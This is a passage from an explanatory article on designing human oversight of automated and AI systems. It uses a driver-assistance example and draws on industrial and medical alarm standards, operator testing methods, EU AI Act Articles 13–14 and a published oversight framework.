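### When to redesign instead

A warning is useful only if the system can detect the problem early enough, the person can do something about it, and its warnings are right often enough for people to act on them. Otherwise, the designer should change the system.

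In the example, the car could slow itself to 35 mph whenever it detected fog. The driver would then only have to watch the road in the degraded state, as in the normal one. The simple on-and-off mental model would be good enough for fog, and the driver would not have to react to a warning. The car should still display why it is slowing, so that the driver doesn't override it by pressing the accelerator.

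The handover also gives the driver too little time. A driver who takes three seconds to respond has only one second left before the steering stops. If the car began slowing when the lane markings became faint, the driver would have more time.

Dobbe describes a crash in which no warning could have worked. In 2016, a Tesla using Autopilot, the company's earlier driver-assistance system, hit a truck crossing a highway near Williston, Florida, and the Tesla's driver died. The NTSB found that the system was not designed to identify a truck crossing its path and could not do so, and that the design let drivers stop paying attention for long periods. Dobbe concludes that the manufacturer should either make the system detect such trucks or restrict it to situations where missing one can't cause a crash.

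He also lists three of Leveson's principles for systems that people and software control together. Applied to the example, they would mean:

- Provide more than one way to reach safety. The driver could take over with the wheel, the brake or the button.
- Let people act in steps. The car could hand over the speed first and the steering a few seconds later.
- Make mistakes visible while people can still correct them. If the driver switched off the steering by accident, the car could sound an alarm and keep steering for two more seconds.

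### What alarm standards ask for

Engineers at industrial plants learned to limit alarms after computers made them easy to add. On older control panels, each alarm needed its own wiring and space, so engineers had to choose carefully. With digital controls, they could add an alarm by typing in a number, and some installers routinely set two for every measurement.

Three documents now guide much of this work. EEMUA 191 is a British industry guide, ISA-18.2 is an American standard for process plants, and IEC 60601-1-8 is an international standard for medical electrical equipment.

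| | Operator's response | Priorities | Alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| EEMUA 191 | Each alarm should have a defined response | About 5% high, 15% medium and 80% low | Under one per 10 minutes in normal operation; under 10 in the first 10 minutes after a major upset |
| ISA-18.2 | An alarm must require a timely response, which the plant documents | Based on consequences and time available, with a similar suggested split | About one per 10 minutes is acceptable and two is the most that is manageable; more than 10 is a flood |
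| IEC 60601-1-8 | Immediate for high priority, prompt for medium, awareness for low | Based on how serious the harm could be and how soon it could occur | No general limit |

A useful test for an AI warning is whether it requires a response. "Driver assistance degraded" would fail this test unless the designer had decided what the driver should do. Many of a coding agent's permission requests would not count as alarms under ISA-18.2, because nothing abnormal has happened. If an agent made 50 requests in two hours, the user would have to answer one every 2.4 minutes, more than four times the comfortable rate in these guides.

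The medical standard also separates alarms about the patient from alarms about the equipment. A loose sensor, for example, triggers a technical alarm so that staff do not take missing data to mean that the patient is well.

The rate limits come largely from experience in control rooms, where operators sit at a desk and often have minutes to respond, so the limits may not suit a driver. A low alarm rate also doesn't mean the alarms are correct, and a designer could achieve it by deleting alarms that people need. Before removing an alarm, the designer should check whether operators have another way to notice the fault.

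### Testing with operators

Operators need to experience the failure itself, with all its effects and alerts, because people may respond well to one alarm and badly to six. Boeing's tests of the 737 MAX left out the other alerts that a faulty sensor would cause. A better test would work like this:

1. Let the system work normally for long enough that people come to expect it.
2. Cause a failure without announcing it, and let every resulting alert sound.
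3. In other sessions, cause a failure that the self-check misses, and one in which the warning itself does not work.
4. Record what people do and when, then ask what they thought the system was doing.
5. Compare them with a group that uses the old design.

The researchers could use Leveson's four kinds of control error to decide what to look for. In the driving example, they would count drivers who pressed the button during a handover, failed to slow down in fog, took the wheel too late, or sped up again before the fog had cleared.

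Small tests can find serious problems but can't rule out rare ones. If all 20 drivers in a test respond correctly, the true failure rate could still be as high as 14%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Showing that it is below 1% would take about 300 drivers with no failures.

Designers therefore have to keep looking for mismatches after deployment. Dobbe recommends audits, incident investigations and a system for reporting problems. He notes that people stop reporting when the system is confusing, nobody follows up, or they fear that someone will use the information against them. Designers should also repeat the tests after an update that changes what the AI system can do.

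### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act will turn some of these practices into legal duties for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Article 13 requires developers to provide instructions that cover the system's purpose, accuracy and limitations, the known circumstances that could make it dangerous, and how people should interpret its output and oversee it.

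Article 14 requires developers to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to:

- understand its abilities and limits, and detect when it behaves abnormally
- remain aware that they may rely on it too much
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override its output
- stop it safely

These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used in areas the Act lists, such as hiring and critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety rules. Cars and aircraft come under separate safety laws, so the two articles don't apply to them directly.

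A developer can easily prove that it gave people instructions, but not that they understood them. The drivers in Victor's study crashed despite having been given instructions. A quiz would not have identified the pilots in Sarter and Woods's study who knew the right facts but did not apply them.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) warns that the requirements are hard to turn into measurable criteria and that standard ways of evaluating systems may not be enough. It argues that without good tests, oversight can become an illusion of control, with the overseer blamed for failures they could not prevent. Prediction questions and tests during failures would be better evidence than a signed training record, though Article 14 does not specifically require either.

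### A framework for oversight, and what researchers have tested

Gaube and colleagues propose a broader framework for deciding whether oversight can work. They distinguish among people who check individual outputs in real time, people who look for patterns and redesign the system, and people who enforce legal and contractual rules. This distinction matters for silent failures because a driver may never notice that the car misses one kind of obstacle, but an engineer who studies thousands of trips could.

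They also set out five conditions that oversight has to meet. Each suggests a question about the driver-assistance example:

| Condition | Question for the example |
|---|---|
| Information is available | Does the system detect fog and show this to the driver? |
| The person detects it | Does the driver notice the amber icon? |
| The person interprets it correctly | Does the driver know that amber means "slow down"? |
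| The person is able to intervene | Is the driver alert, skilled and willing to brake? |
| The intervention is feasible | Is there enough time and space to slow down? |

The state comparison deals mainly with information and interpretation, while the framework adds practical matters such as authority, workload and who is responsible. Gaube and colleagues turned the framework into a template and applied it to hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, they found that each of two overseers might leave a problem to the other. They considered the template useful but did not measure whether it reduced errors or harm.

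Other practices have varying support:

| Practice | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Process models | Dobbe uses them to explain past failures, without a trial |
| Formal comparison | Reproduced a known autopilot surprise and found new ones in a proposed repair |
| Making states distinguishable | A logical argument; Moses and Shamo did not test their design with operators |
| Giving reasons and showing limits | Improved driving in simulators |
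| Choosing alerts by what people already know | Improved detection in DroneWorld |
| The four-part warning | Support for some parts only |
| Planting failures to test people | Revealed missed defects and approvals of dangerous commands |
| The oversight framework | Its authors applied it to four fields |

To test the five-step method directly, researchers could give several design teams the same system and ask a randomly chosen half of the teams to use the method. They could then expose operators of every team's version to the same failures, including some the designers had not anticipated, and count how many operators responded correctly in time.
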